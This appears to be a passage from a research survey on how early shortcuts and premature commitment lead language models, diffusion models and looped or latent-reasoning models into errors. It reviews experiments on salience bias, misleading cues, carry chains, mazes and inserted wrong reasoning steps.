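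Whether reasoning weakens a shortcut seems to depend on the model. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on questions about sentences with complicated syntax, some describing plausible events and others implausible ones. A model that guesses from plausibility should do worse on the implausible ones. On hard questions about very complex sentences, switching on Claude's reasoning mode raised accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8% for plausible sentences and from 15.6% to 60.8% for implausible ones, which removed the small advantage of plausibility. But with Gemini and DeepSeek, reasoning helped more on the plausible sentences.

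Of these studies, *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) comes closest to examining the first steps of a run. It examined small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to reason on its outputs). The first few tokens of a response strongly influenced how these models reasoned. Openings such as "Okay" or "Alright" consistently led to backtracking, longer responses with more checking, and better results on math benchmarks. The models' choice of strategy correlated more with irrelevant wording than with the structure of the problem. A superficial early cue can therefore affect a whole run, though here it led to more checking, which presumably helps the model recover from errors.

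### Shortcuts when no steps are written

Two studies of artificial tasks show what such shortcuts can look like when a model has to answer without writing anything down. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, trained small transformers on chains of assignments such as

a = +1; b = −a; c = +b; d = −c

with the assignments in random order. The model had to give the value of every variable, +1 or −1. The natural method is to start with a and follow the chain. But models trained from scratch on chains of 12 variables learned the last variable before almost all the others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models perhaps counted minus signs. An even number means that the last variable is +1, and an odd number means that it is −1. The last variable is also easy to find, because its name appears only once.

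Counting minus signs always gives the right answer for the last variable, but not for the middle ones, where only some of the signs matter. Models trained on the first five variables and the last one did significantly worse on the six in between than models without access to the shortcut. The models learned this shortcut early in training, not early in a run.

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, found a similar rule in arithmetic. In the problem m = 16 − 5, z = m − 11, b = z + 22, a model can skip the intermediate values and chain the numbers in the order they appear. This gives 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22, which is correct. But if the second statement is z = 11 − m, chaining gives 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44, while the correct answer is still 22. The shortcut fails because m is now being subtracted.

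Lin and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on problems of up to five steps. When the statements always followed the order of the calculation, the model learned to work through them internally. It solved every problem of the lengths it had trained on, 99% of those with six steps, and nearly 90% of those with seven. When the statements in the training problems were shuffled, the model learned to chain numbers instead. On five-step problems with the statements in order, it was right 92% of the time if no variable was subtracted, 20% if one was, and 5% or less if two or more were.

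Large models showed the same weakness when they had to answer directly. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two, so the number of steps was not the main difficulty. The result doesn't carry over to written reasoning, where a model can write "m = 11" and use it in the next step. It may be more relevant to latent reasoning, where researchers have also looked for surface matching.

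### The car-wash problem

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four leading models that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. In a later test of 53 models by the company Opper AI, 42 recommended walking on a single attempt, and only 5 gave the right answer on all ten attempts. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, because the distance stands out and the need for the car is unstated. One response it reproduces calls the question trickier than it sounds and then recommends walking.

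The most detailed study of the problem is by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*. They measured a model's preference as

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

and then replaced one part of the question at a time. If the distance drives the decision, replacing it should change s a lot, and replacing the goal of washing the car should change it little. With one method of replacement, the distance had between 8.7 and 38 times as much influence as the goal, depending on the model. With another, the ratio ranged from 1.2 to 19. The current version of the paper therefore treats the finding as qualitative. The distance matters more than the goal, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much more.

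In a second test, which is easier to interpret, Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for both the car wash and a coffee shop, which is sensible to walk to if it is close. A model that reasoned correctly would choose to drive to the car wash at every distance. But the preference for driving rose with distance along a similar S-shaped curve for both destinations, and in the six models of the first version it overtook walking somewhere between 800 metres and 3 kilometres. At 10 kilometres, these models would therefore give the right answer about the car wash for the wrong reason. The goal did affect the answers, especially in Qwen3.5-27B, but only by shifting the curve.

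To see whether the problem is more general, the researchers wrote a benchmark of 500 questions in which a tempting cue, such as a closer, faster or cheaper option, often conflicts with an unstated requirement. In one question, for example, a nearby gas station can't repair tyres. In the paper's first version, which counted a question as solved only if all ten attempts were right, none of the 14 models solved more than 75%. The current version reports a mean accuracy of 84.2%, but only 61.5% on questions like the car-wash problem, where an object has to be at the destination.

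Even these scores can overstate a model's ability, because a model that always prefers the more demanding option will do well whenever that option is correct, even if it misses the hidden requirement. Li and colleagues therefore made 100 pairs of questions, with the requirement present in one version and absent in the other. When it was present, ten models chose the right option 73% of the time if an object had to be there, and 92% to 100% of the time for other requirements. GPT-5.4 got only 47% of the questions about an object's presence right. When the requirement was absent, the models still chose the demanding option in 19% to 28% of cases.

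The pairs also gave weaker support for a proposed remedy, asking models to list the necessary conditions before answering. This raised Llama 4 Scout's score on the 500-question benchmark from 51.2% to 57.8%, but the whole gain came from questions where the requirement was absent. Where it was present, the score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. On the new pairs, the researchers compared three prompts across four models, and only one of the twelve comparisons showed a reliable improvement, of about 4 percentage points.

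The car-wash results show that one salient number can outweigh the purpose of a question, even in recent models. They don't show when this happens during a run, because Li and colleagues measured the preference s at a fixed answer position without letting the model reason first, and the benchmarks score only the final choice.

### When a cue takes effect

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) do follow a cue's effect through the run in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. They added one sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice medical questions. In one condition, the sentence was an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong option (an evidence cue). In another, it asserted that the wrong option was correct (an answer cue).

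Both kinds of cue led the models to choose the suggested option, and answer cues, which assert an answer without evidence, did so more often. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 chose the suggested option 63% of the time with evidence cues and 73% with answer cues. GPT-5.4 did so 21% and 49% of the time. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 47% to 20% with evidence cues and 13% with answer cues. An answer cue raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the suggested option by 71 percentage points when it came from an authority, but by only 4 when it came from the patient.

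To find out when the cues took effect, Linzmayer and Elhadad selected 40 responses, 20 for each kind of cue, in which the smaller model chose the suggested wrong option without mentioning the cue. They cut each response at every fourth sentence, placed the part before the cut under the same question without the cue, and had the model complete each partial response 30 times. With the cue gone, any remaining tendency to choose the wrong option had to come from the reasoning already written.

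The probability of the wrong option first reached 0.5 at a median of 35% of the way through the response with evidence cues and 72% with answer cues. Averaged over the whole response, the probability was 0.56 for evidence cues and 0.24 for answer cues. The invented claim in an evidence cue seems to enter the reasoning early, and later steps build on it. An answer cue leaves much less trace in the text until the model nears its conclusion.

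The evidence-cue result looks like lock-in, since the model often failed to recover even after the original source of the error had disappeared. But the researchers chose only responses that ended in the wrong answer, so the result can't provide a recovery rate. They also didn't compare these responses with ordinary ones, so the late rise with answer cues may just reflect a general tendency of models to commit to an answer late. The sample was only 40 responses, all from one fairly small model.

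In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) also resampled responses from different points, but left the cue in place. They call a step consequential if it changes the probability of the model's final answer by more than 0.1, with enough samples to be confident of the change. They had the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, in its reasoning mode, judge 100 personal stories in which the writer was in the wrong, according to a strong community consensus. Without a cue, 58% of the model's responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested that the writer was not in the wrong, only 15% did. The model judged the writer not in the wrong 95% of the time with that suggestion and 37% of the time without it.

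In most of the cued responses, then, no written step made much difference to the answer. In one example that Du and colleagues plot, the model was almost certain of its answer throughout. The cue had almost settled the answer before the reasoning began. This differs from lock-in as defined earlier, because there was no early wrong step for later steps to undo.

This seems to conflict with the medical study, where answer cues took effect late, probably because the two experiments measured different things. While the cue stays in the prompt, the model can reread it at every step, and the answer may be nearly certain from the start. If the researcher removes the cue, only its influence on the written text remains, and for an answer cue this may be slight until the conclusion. The two-state model makes a similar distinction between a single early error and a disturbance that acts at every step.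 The models and tasks also differed, so a proper test would apply both methods to the same responses.

Du and colleagues found much less early commitment in problems without a planted cue. For math problems that Qwen3 models got wrong, they measured how often the final wrong answer had been the likely outcome throughout the run. This was true of 1% to 3% of wrong responses with reasoning mode off, and of 12.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with it on. That model usually reached its wrong answers gradually. These figures are evidence against the idea that the first step normally decides the outcome, at least for small models on math problems.

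### How often problems contain such cues

Planted cues show that a cue can cause an error, but the size of the effect in an experiment is not the size of the problem in ordinary use. That also depends on how common such cues are:

added error rate = share of problems with the cue × rise in the error rate on those problems

A cue that raises the error rate by 40 percentage points on problems where it appears adds 0.8 points to the overall error rate if it appears in 1 problem in 50, and 8 points if it appears in 1 in 5.

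Researchers have measured the second factor much more often than the first. The count mentioned earlier, which found misleading keywords in 3 of 18 comparison problems, covers one type of cue in a few collections of exercises. Aoki and colleagues added a tempting statement to the apple problems for each step they tested, and the car-wash benchmark consists mostly of conflicts that its makers designed. Misleading cues occur naturally in medicine, where clinicians sometimes copy a wrong diagnosis from one note to the next until it reads like confirmed history. Linzmayer and Elhadad cite such cases as a motivation for their study, but their cues were artificial and always came after the answer options, where a model might give them more weight than it would give a line in a long medical record.

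## Experiments on diffusion and latent-reasoning models

A chain of thought shows the order in which a model wrote its steps, but not when it settled on its answer. That timing is easier to study in masked diffusion models, which reveal hidden positions one by one. Researchers can log which token a model fixed first and what was still hidden at that moment. The log is especially informative for long addition, where it is easy to work out which digits depend on which. Kim and No used this log to measure something close to the error gap defined earlier.

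### Carry chains

The models in this study add two 32-digit numbers, and confidence decoding lets them reveal the digits of the sum in any order. Whether a digit is right can depend on a carry from far to the right. The sum s of a column's two digits determines what the column does with a carry:

- If s is 8 or less, the column kills the carry. It passes nothing to the left, whatever arrives from the right.
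- If s is 10 or more, the column generates a carry, again whatever arrives.
- If s is 9, the column propagates. It passes on a carry only if it receives one.

A carry chain is an unbroken row of propagating columns, and the column just to the left of it is the chain head. Here is a short invented case:

2458 + 3546 = 6004

From the right, 8 + 6 = 14 generates a carry. The next two columns, 5 + 4 and 4 + 5, both sum to 9, so they pass it on. The chain head, 2 + 3, receives the carry, so its digit is 6.

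Suppose the model reveals the head first, using a local rule that the carry coming into a column equals the carry going out of it. Since 2 + 3 = 5 sends no carry out, the rule implies that none comes in, and the model writes 5. If it gets the other digits right, the answer is 5004. With 2451 in place of 2458, the units column would generate no carry, the correct sum would be 5997, and the same guess of 5 would be right. If the head generates a carry but none comes in, the model writes a digit that is too large. In 7451 + 6546 = 13997, the head is 7 + 6, so the rule predicts an incoming carry and the model writes 4 instead of 3.

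When the digits are random, a column's own digits give no information about the carry arriving from the right, so a guess based on them should be right about half the time. The window rule described earlier, which looks a few columns to the right, is far more reliable. The model seems to use the local guess when every column in the window propagates, but it isn't obvious why training would produce this guess rather than another.

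### Error rates with and without early commitment

Kim and No compared three ways of training the same small network on 20,000 random additions. The standard method hides random digits of the answer and trains the network to fill them in. PUMA instead trains on the partial answers that confidence decoding would visit, revealing the correct digits at the positions where the network is most confident. PAPL keeps the random hiding but gives extra weight to digits that the network already predicts well. Both newer methods aim to make training resemble how the network will later be used.

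The researchers then examined 2,281 additions with long carry chains. The 751 early digits described above come from the PUMA model's answers to these problems.

| When the PUMA model revealed the chain head | Cases | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any chain digit | 751 | 310 | 41% |
| Later | 1,530 | 22 | 1.4% |
| All cases | 2,281 | 332 | 14.6% |

The paper gives the counts in the first and last rows. The middle row follows by subtraction, because every failed answer had a wrong digit at the chain head. The error gap is therefore about 40 percentage points, and a third of the cases account for 93% of the errors.

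The early digits were wrong only where the local rule assumed the wrong carry. The model trained with random hiding rarely committed so early. It revealed the head first in 0.2% of cases and got 18 of the 2,281 wrong. Its wrong heads still appeared too early, typically while 82% of the chain was hidden. But early commitment was a serious problem only when the training method encouraged it.

### Decoding in a different order

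Such a gap could arise because some additions are harder than others. To test this, Kim and No used the same trained models and problems and changed only the order in which the digits were decoded. Decoding from right to left, as in school arithmetic, makes each carry easy to recover from the digit just revealed. The decoder supplies no carries or correct digits, so the model still has to work them out itself.

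| Shortest carry chain | Random hiding, confidence order | PUMA, confidence order | PUMA, right to left | PAPL, confidence order | PAPL, right to left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary additions | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 4 columns | 99.8% | 86.8% | 100% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| 12 columns | 99.6% | 86.4% | 100% | 61.8% | 72.4% |
| 20 columns | 98.4% | 82.6% | 100% | 46.2% | 58.0% |
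| 28 columns | 99.2% | 90.8% | 100% | 2.6% | 3.0% |

The PUMA model solved every test problem when it worked from right to left, as did the model trained with random hiding. The PUMA model could therefore do the calculation, so the order of the steps must have caused its errors. The right-to-left result is much stronger evidence of this than the gap alone.

PAPL damaged the model in a different way. On the longest carry chains, using the right order barely helped, so the model apparently could not handle those carries in any order. The table shows results for the weaker of two PAPL settings. The stronger one failed even on ordinary additions.

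A larger network did not solve the problem. When PUMA had about 26 times as many parameters, its accuracy under confidence decoding rose from 86.8% to 98.8% on chains of at least 4 columns, but fell from 90.8% to 73.0% on chains of at least 28. The larger model also made a few mistakes when decoding from right to left, so the decoding order did not cause all of its errors.

The same failure appears in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. On 200 additions with a chain of 28 columns, the model solved 183 when it filled in the digits in order of confidence and all 200 when it worked from right to left. Fifteen of the 17 wrong answers had a wrong digit at the chain head, and the model had given those digits an average probability of 0.96. Confidence order was still much better than random order, in which the model solved only 48.5% of the problems.

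In these additions, an early error does not always cause more errors. The answer 5004, for example, has only one wrong digit. But standard confidence decoding never changes a digit once it is revealed, so the recovery rate r from the two-state model is zero by design, and a single error makes the whole answer wrong.

### Mazes and other puzzles

Wrong steps do spread in the maze task, where the model labels each open cell as on or off the only path from start to goal. In the middle of a long corridor, the nearby cells look much the same whether or not the corridor leads to the goal. The reference order is dead-end filling, which labels dead-end cells first, then cells that become dead ends once those are filled in, and finally the remaining path.

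On mazes whose solution includes a corridor of at least 60 cells, Kim and No found that confidence decoding solved 93.0% after random hiding, 67.5% after PUMA and 56.0% after PAPL. Dead-end filling raised these to 100%, 98.5% and 100%. In 80% of the failures they analysed, the wrong cells formed one continuous path, as a cascade would produce. But such long corridors are rare, and on mazes with shorter ones, dead-end filling sometimes did slightly worse than confidence decoding after random hiding.

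The order mattered less in two other tasks. In ListOps, the model evaluates nested expressions, such as the larger of two inner results. At the deepest level seen in training, the PUMA model got 83.0% right in confidence order and 78.2% when it had to finish the inner operations first. The model trained with random hiding got 99.6% either way. PUMA had made the model worse at the task itself, and working from the inside out did not fix that.

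In Countdown, the solver must turn four given numbers into a target through a chain of arithmetic operations. On puzzles with at least 11 recorded solutions, the PUMA model found a valid chain 36.4% of the time, compared with 98.1% after random hiding. When the researchers filled in a random half of a correct solution, the PUMA model completed 99.9% of these puzzles. It could apparently continue a consistent solution but had trouble starting one. This fits the idea that early steps are the weak point, although filling in half the solution also leaves much less to solve.

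Committing early to the most confident step is harmful only when the confidence comes from a misleading pattern. In Sudoku, it can help. PUMA raised accuracy on blank cells from 62.9% to 75.3%, and confidence decoding beat two decoding orders taken from Sudoku solvers. A confident early digit is often one that the rules already force, and it narrows the choices for other cells.

### Reopening revealed tokens

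If a wrong digit survives because the decoder can't change it, letting the decoder hide it again should help. Kim and No tested several methods of doing this on additions with chains of at least 28 columns, where the PUMA model scored 90.1% without them. Three methods that hide some digits again during decoding raised the score to between 90.9% and 93.1%. A fourth, which uses a learned score to choose suspicious digits, reached 95.1%. Hiding and regenerating part of the finished answer gave 96.5%.

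Only a compute-heavy check nearly solved the problem, reaching 99.9% accuracy. It hides each digit of the finished answer in turn, computes that digit's probability given all the others, and revises the least probable one. Each round takes 33 runs of the network. The whole chain is visible by that stage, so the model can detect that the head doesn't fit.

The same check barely helped on the mazes with long corridors, where it raised the PUMA model's accuracy from 67.5% to 68.5%. When the model hides one wrong cell, the wrong cells next to it remain visible and support the same mistake. A single error surrounded by correct steps is therefore much easier to repair than one that other steps already depend on. None of the methods helped the PAPL model on the addition task, where its accuracy stayed at about 3%.

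### Early commitment in word problems

Diffusion language models also commit too early when they write ordinary text. *Just on Time* (Kohut, Shykula and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to speed up these models by fixing a token as soon as the top choice is sufficiently more probable than the runner-up, for example 90 times as probable. The threshold is lower for tokens next to text that is already visible.

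The researchers examined the mistakes the method made with the diffusion model Dream-7B on 500 GSM8K problems. In one problem, a recipe makes 32 ounces of sauce and uses half as many ounces of tomatoes. The model settled on "× 2" where it needed "/2", then multiplied correctly and got 64 ounces instead of 16. The rest of the solution was consistent with the wrong sign, much as in the problem about Ann's pens. Another problem had 110 coins, with 30 more gold coins than silver. The model correctly found that there were 40 silver coins, but then gave 40 as the number of gold coins.

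Ordinary decoding also made these kinds of errors, so the method did not introduce them. Ordinary decoding solved 83.2% of the problems. Early fixing solved 81.0% with a threshold of 90, a difference that could easily be chance, and 71.4% with a threshold of 30. With the stricter threshold, it also corrected some answers that ordinary decoding had got wrong. The paper reports these as 5.2%, which may be a share of all 500 problems.

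Kohut and colleagues also found that the problems with the most early commitment had the fewest errors. At the threshold of 90, the error rate was 7% in the fifth of problems where the method saved the most steps and 30% in the fifth where it saved the fewest. Easy problems can be solved both quickly and correctly, so a simple comparison of runs with more and less early commitment would have suggested that early commitment improves accuracy, even though lowering the threshold on the same problems clearly reduced it.

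In theory, the order might not matter. If the model's probabilities were exactly right given everything revealed so far, sampling one token at a time would give the right distribution of texts in any order. The paper also bounds the chance that the runner-up later overtakes a fixed token. If one of the two is correct and the top choice was τ times as probable, the chance is at most 2/(1 + τ), or about 2% for τ = 90. But the assumption that the probabilities are exactly right is very strong for problems with a single right answer. The question determines every digit, so such a model would give each correct digit a probability of 1 before revealing anything. Shortcuts are cases where the probabilities are wrong, and a stricter threshold may not help with those.

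### When the answer appears before the reasoning

A diffusion model can also finalize its answer before it finishes the reasoning that appears above it. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, compared ordinary decoding with a rule that reveals tokens only within 16 positions of the leftmost hidden one. On 1,069 GSM8K problems, the rule raised LLaDA-8B's accuracy from 76.9% to 82.5%. It corrected 59.5% of the errors in which the answer had come first and 16.4% of the other errors.

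Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the share of responses in which the answer came first from 15.9% to 24.5%, and slightly lowered accuracy under ordinary decoding. The model produced more visible reasoning, but it often filled in that reasoning after it could no longer change its answer.

These comparisons don't show whether the early answer caused the errors, so the researchers also ran a controlled test. They turned 640 problems into four-option questions and reserved one position for the letter of the answer. In one condition, they kept that position hidden until about halfway through decoding. In the control condition, they held back a reasoning token that would otherwise have appeared at about the same time as the answer.

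| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped all three models more than delaying a reasoning token, so early commitment to the answer caused some errors. The size of the effect is harder to generalise because reserving a position for the answer made the models answer extremely early. LLaDA-8B answered after about 2% of the steps, compared with 23% in its free-form answers to competition problems. The control also doesn't rule out that an answer position is more influential than an average word.

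The effect also depends on how much room the response has. On competition problems, restricting the order raised LLaDA-8B's accuracy by 9.3 percentage points when the response had room for 256 tokens, but by only 0.4 points with 1,024. *HiLo-RD* (2026) examined 155 cases in which a model was wrong with room for 512 tokens and right with 1,024. Just before the model fixed its first token near the end of the response, its attention concentrated there while the middle was still unresolved. Delaying the final positions let the model reach the right answer within the original 512 tokens. The researchers chose the cases for this pattern, so the sample can't show how common it is.

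Answering early is riskiest when the calculations behind the answer are still uncertain. *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) hid the final answer and some of the intermediate digits in 2,000 correct arithmetic solutions. When the model was more uncertain about the hidden intermediate digits, its error rate on the answer was 17.3 to 29.9 percentage points higher. Code may be less prone to this problem because a program has no short final answer separate from its working. Yeom and colleagues found no clear benefit from restricting the decoding order on two programming benchmarks.

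### Reversals in a looped model

Unlike the models described so far, which usually can't undo a step, a looped transformer can, because each pass produces a new hidden state. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, tracked this process in Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeatedly applies the same four layers.

Huginn's developers trained it with a randomly varying number of passes, so its final layers can turn the hidden state after any pass into a prediction. Cui and Ye recorded the prediction after each of 30 passes. They needed no separate probe, because each prediction is the answer the model would have given if it had stopped there. They used 260 four-option questions and asked each one with the options in 25 different orders.

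In one example, the model had to classify starfish after being told that they aren't fish. It at first spread its probability over the options, then settled on "fish", and later changed to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a reversal when one option led for at least three passes in a row and a different one later led for at least three and became the final answer. They found reversals in 32% of the runs.

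In 72% of the reversals, the abandoned option was the distractor closest to the question. Closeness here means the similarity between numerical representations of the question and of each option, which reflects meaning as well as shared words. Early passes therefore seem to favour a superficial match, much as models that write out their reasoning favoured statements that shared a name with the question. The figure covers only reversals, so it excludes runs that chose the closest distractor and stayed with it. It therefore doesn't show how often the model first chose that distractor, or how often it abandoned it after choosing it.

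In the other reversals, the model abandoned the second-closest distractor (22%) or the least similar one (6%). All the shares add up to 100%, so none of the reported reversals were away from the correct answer. Either the model never abandoned a correct answer, which would be remarkable, or the table omits such cases.

Of all reversals, 52% ended on the correct answer. About 17% of the runs therefore moved from a wrong option to the right one, so lock-in is not inevitable. Cui and Ye report that runs with a reversal were 34% more accurate than the others. The two groups contain different questions, so this comparison can't show that reversing caused the higher accuracy.

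The numbers also give a rough estimate of how often the model failed to recover. The 34% is more likely a relative difference, which would mean that runs without a reversal were right about 39% of the time. If it meant percentage points, they would have been right 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing. On the relative reading, about 42% of all runs ended in a wrong answer without a reversal. Some of these may never have settled early on one option, but failure to recover was probably more common than recovery even in this model.

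Another test kept the question the same but changed the wrong options. The model took 54% more passes to settle when those options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. The result doesn't show whether the extra passes led to the right answer.

### Other looped models

Huginn's frequent reversals may not be typical of looped models. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) tested eight looped models, including Huginn, in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. In six of them, the first pass fixed the final choice for 76% to 89% of the tokens they generated. Huginn fixed 33% on its first pass and needed 8 to 11 of its 16 passes to settle 90%. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy, so these early choices are usually correct.

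Later passes can also make correct predictions wrong. Olszowiec and colleagues measured how well each pass predicted the next token of a prompt. In the two Ouro models tuned for reasoning, the loop changed 9.1% and 6.3% of predictions from right to wrong, and only 7.0% and 3.9% from wrong to right. But Huginn's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 62.0% over its passes. The test measures how well the models predict the text of a prompt, not how well they solve problems.

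*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) found a similar problem in TRM, a looped model that solves Sudokus. Between its 36th and 72nd updates, TRM changed an average of 77 predictions per puzzle and ended with 0.21 more wrong cells. A redesigned model made 24 changes over the same period and ended with 1.25 fewer wrong cells. In the two-state model, more revision can raise both r and e, and whether it helps depends only on their balance.

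Recovery also depends on whether the model receives the prompt more than once. Some looped models, such as Huginn, receive it at every pass, while others receive it only at the start. Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the initial state. Noise 50 times as large as the state had little effect on the models that received the prompt at every pass, but noise four times as large as the state made the others produce broken or unrelated text. Supplying the prompt at every pass can therefore correct a damaged initial state. It would presumably help less against a misleading cue in the prompt, because each pass would supply the cue again too.

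### Do latent steps affect the answer?

Early latent steps can lock in an error only if later steps use them. Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested this in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) using Coconut, which feeds hidden states back into the model in place of written words. They replaced the latent steps for one question with those for another and compared the effect with that of the same swap in written reasoning.

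| Model | Written reasoning: accuracy before and after | Answers changed | Latent steps: accuracy before and after | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

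Giving the model written reasoning from a different question greatly harmed its answers, while giving it latent steps from a different question had almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent steps are placeholders and that the model answers directly from the question. The test may overstate how little the latent steps matter, because the researchers trained the models on logic problems and then tested them on general-knowledge questions, for which the latent steps may never have been useful.

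They also tested whether Coconut learns shortcuts. In one experiment, option C was correct in about 75% of the training questions but no more often than the other options in the test. The trained model chose C in about 70% of its wrong answers, compared with about 30% after training with balanced answers. In another experiment, they added to each training question a passage related to the right answer that didn't state it. The model trained on these questions was right almost 100% of the time when the test passage was related to the correct answer, 13% of the time without a passage, and almost never when the passage was related to a wrong answer. A model trained without such passages was right slightly more than 60% of the time in all three cases.

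These effects are large, but they don't show that latent reasoning causes them. Any model might learn to rely on a passage that always points to the answer, and the study lacks a matching model trained throughout on written reasoning. The researchers note that errors caused by the passage rose from 20% after the first round of training, which used only written reasoning, to nearly 100% after the second, which introduced latent steps. But the second round also gave the model more time to learn the shortcut.

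Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found that the importance of latent steps depends on the task. They trained small models and then removed the latent steps at test time. On a task about finding paths through a graph, Coconut's accuracy went from 98.0% to 97.8%. On arithmetic, it fell from 35.7% to 7.7%. CODI, a related method, lost nothing on the graph task but fell from 41.8% to 25.6% on arithmetic. However, a version of Coconut with a modified training schedule improved on arithmetic when the latent steps were removed, from 30.8% to 39.1%. The general claim that latent steps are placeholders is therefore too strong.

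The paper's main warning is that patterns researchers read from latent steps can appear without the mechanism they seem to reveal. Earlier work on Coconut found that the model seemed to explore several paths through a graph at once and then narrow them down. Work on CODI found intermediate results of calculations in its latent steps. Aswal and colleagues looked for the same patterns in a control model that had extra positions for "thoughts" but did not feed its hidden state from one to the next. The control showed the same apparent search, and its latent steps matched the intermediate results more often than CODI's did.

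The warning partly applies to the reversals in Huginn. Cui and Ye read the model's actual predictions, so the leading option almost certainly changed. But a record of those changes can't show why the model switched away from an option, or whether choosing it early affected the final answer.

To find out which steps matter, Aswal and colleagues ran their models on one problem, inserted activations saved from another, and measured how far the output moved towards the second problem's answer. In arithmetic, inserting activations at a single latent step had only a small effect, while inserting them at all the latent steps together had a large effect in both Coconut and CODI. This suggests that no single latent step in these models, early or late, had most of the influence on the answer.

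## Experiments that insert a wrong step into the reasoning

Written reasoning is easier to edit than a hidden state. A researcher can take a finished chain of thought, make one step wrong, delete everything after it, and let the model continue. If the final answer is still right, the model has recovered. Repeating the edit at different points shows whether early mistakes do more harm than late ones.

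In the problem about Ann's pens, an early edit would replace "Bob has 12 − 5 = 7 pens" with "Bob has 12 + 5 = 17 pens". A late edit would replace "The answer is 19" with "The answer is 29". In the two-state model, such an edit makes the run wrong at a chosen step, so the drop in final accuracy directly estimates the gap. The model with steady recovery predicts a larger drop for late edits.

Published experiments disagree about the effect of inserting a wrong step, and much of the disagreement comes from their designs. Some researchers delete the steps after the error, while others keep them, and these later steps may contradict the error. The chains also differ in whether they end with a line that states the answer. Most experiments use only problems that the model solved without interference, which leaves out the hardest ones.

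### The case for the first step

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* that the first step matters most. They started with unedited runs in which two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, attempted 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, 64 times each. The researchers split every run at the word "Alternatively", which often marks a change of approach, so the first step is everything before the first "Alternatively". In the benchmark they built later, first steps averaged 1,355 tokens.

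To judge a first step, the researchers stopped the model's thinking right after it, made the model answer, and counted the step as incorrect if the answer was wrong. They left out problems that a model solved every time or never. On the rest, final accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower after an incorrect first step than after a correct one. The difference was 43 points on the problems the distilled model found hardest and 33 points on the easiest.

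This resembles the error gap defined earlier, but a first step without errors also counts as "incorrect" if the model hasn't got far enough to answer, so the gap partly measures how far the model has got through the problem. A run that never uses the word "Alternatively" has only one step, so its first and final answers would nearly always agree. Including such runs would widen the gap without any lock-in. The researchers grouped problems into three levels of difficulty, but difficulty still varies within each level.

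Liao and colleagues then took the model's own write-up of a correct solution, removed the formatted answer and the sentences that repeated it, and placed the rest at the start of the reasoning in a new run, followed by "Alternatively". They made a wrong version by changing the remaining mention of the answer by 1 or 10. For example, one geometry solution ended with m + n = 103 instead of 113. The distilled model's accuracy was 94.8% with the correct version and 28.5% with the wrong one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%.

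These drops are large, but the inserted text is a complete solution with a wrong number in its last line, which is not much like an early mistake. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the model checks a result it has apparently just reached. It also included no matching edit later in the run, so it can't show that early errors do more harm than late ones.

### A benchmark of bad starts

The third test, a benchmark called LaBoR, uses a model's own mistakes. Liao and colleagues collected about 100 competition problems and had the distilled 7-billion-parameter model write up to eight first steps for each, which gave 667 candidates. They removed the first steps from which the model could already give the right answer, leaving 495. Next they removed those from which either that model or a 14-billion-parameter relative still reached the right answer, leaving 301. Finally, they kept one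 first step per problem, leaving 53.

Eight open reasoning models then attempted each problem twice, once alone and once with the wrong first step already written into the model's thinking. Seven of the models did worse with the wrong start, typically by 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was unaffected and had the highest accuracy, 47.2%. The test had only 53 problems, so a drop of 11.4 points is about six problems. Two of the models had been trained further by other developers from the same 32-billion-parameter base. Without the wrong start, both were more accurate than the base, but the wrong start lowered their accuracy by about 9.5 points, compared with 3.7 for the base. That difference is about three problems, so it is at most a hint that further training can make a model worse at recovering from a wrong step.

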